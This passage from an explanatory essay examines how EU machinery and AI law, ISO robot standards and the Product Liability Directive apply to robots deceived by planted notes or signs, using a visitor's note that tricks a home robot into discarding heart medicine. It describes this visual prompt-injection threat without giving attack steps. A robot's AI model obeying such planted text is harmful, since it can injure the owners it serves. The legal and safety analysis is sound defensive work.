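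This would help the owner of the tablets only to a limited extent. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so losing heart medicine might qualify, but losing a wallet would not. An owner who lies to the robot isn't obviously a third party, though the manufacturer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes readily predictable human behaviour. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. That exception could matter a great deal, because at present nobody can make a vision-language model reliably ignore false text and still obey true text.

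The regulation may not apply to the robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, which might include a domestic robot with Wi-Fi. It also excludes weapons and most motor vehicles, so driverless taxis come under other laws. It fits robots in factories and warehouses best.

The regulation adds duties relevant to calibrated trust for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to its operators what it will do and why. It must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Machine-learning systems of this kind that perform safety functions also face a stricter assessment involving an outside body. It is debatable whether a policy whose weights are fixed before sale is "self-evolving". The stricter assessment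 would in any case cover a learned person-detector that stops the arm, but probably not the policy that decides what goes in the bin.

A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removes machinery from direct application of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements include protection against inputs designed to make a model err, which covers adversarial patches and arguably misleading signs. But the omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component, and its preamble excludes AI that serves only automation or convenience. Clearing tables seems to count as convenience. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect will depend on what the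 Commission writes.

### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

Laws of this kind set goals and leave the methods to technical standards. The European draft standard for the provision on corruption, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was still unpublished in June 2026. It also addresses the clause on malicious attempts but explicitly excludes the safety of control systems, so it may offer little to a manufacturer worried about planted notes.

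The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, replaced one from 2011. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the first part now sorts robots into two classes, sets a test of maximum force for one of them, and adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. Its table of contents, published by ISO (2025), lists clauses on monitoring speed limits, keeping a distance from people, and limiting power and force. Some requirements for robots that work beside people came from an earlier specification, according to The Robot Report. A second part of the standard covers the whole installation around the robot.

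These are mostly the independent limits described above, so the standard's protection against collisions should largely hold even if the robot is deceived. But the standard's scope (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore doesn't cover a two-armed robot that clears a table in a home, even if its arms are similar to those of a factory robot.

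Robots that balance may fall over when they lose power. Cutting the power stops a fixed arm safely, but it could make a humanoid fall on the child the shutdown was meant to protect. IEEE (2025) concluded that the existing framework was not designed for humanoids, since most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, such robots were already in use at workplaces, and no published standard dealt with their hazards there.

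That standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, according to the draft's scope at ISO. For homes, the draft refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. No finished standard written for robots that balance therefore covers a humanoid sold to a household in 2026.

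### Who answers for the harm

If a visitor leaves a note that tricks a robot into throwing away its owner's heart tablets, and the owner ends up in hospital, the visitor is the obvious person to blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines, whose makers can't fully predict what they will do and so may not deserve blame for it. The gap is smaller when someone deceives the robot, because at least one person meant it to act as it did.

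The visitor's guilt doesn't clear the manufacturer. A pharmacist who hands over drugs on a crudely forged prescription is also at fault, because checking prescriptions is part of the job. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable even without fault. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, and a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can try to recover the money from the visitor afterwards.

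The dispute would then be about whether a robot that obeys a stranger's note is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Researchers have published enough experiments with signs and notes that a manufacturer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. The manufacturer is also the only party that can correct the weakness in every robot at once. But if a forgery would have fooled a careful person, the fact that it fooled the robot is weak evidence of a defect, just as a pharmacist isn't careless for accepting an excellent forged prescription.

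Some of the responsibility can fall on the owner. An owner who lies to the robot to get round a rule against handling medicine has largely caused the loss, and so has one who ignores a clear warning that the robot can't work around medicine. A court should be more sceptical of blaming the owner if the manufacturer advertised a robot that clears tables and then excluded, in small print, most of the things people keep on tables.

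Proving any of this requires records. The Machinery Regulation requires the machines it covers to keep records of changes to safety software for five years and, if they are autonomous, data on safety-related decisions for one year. But these logs are only for manufacturers to demonstrate compliance to national authorities, and they need not include a picture of the note. The liability directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which helps only if the evidence exists. A robot that kept all its video would make deception much easier to prove, but it would also keep a permanent recording of the owner's home.

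Sometimes nobody is deceiving the robot, as when the owner's own glass happens to cover part of a note. Whatever makes the robot unsafe in that case would also make it unsafe if a visitor covered the words on purpose, so the manufacturer's liability shouldn't depend on who moved the glass.
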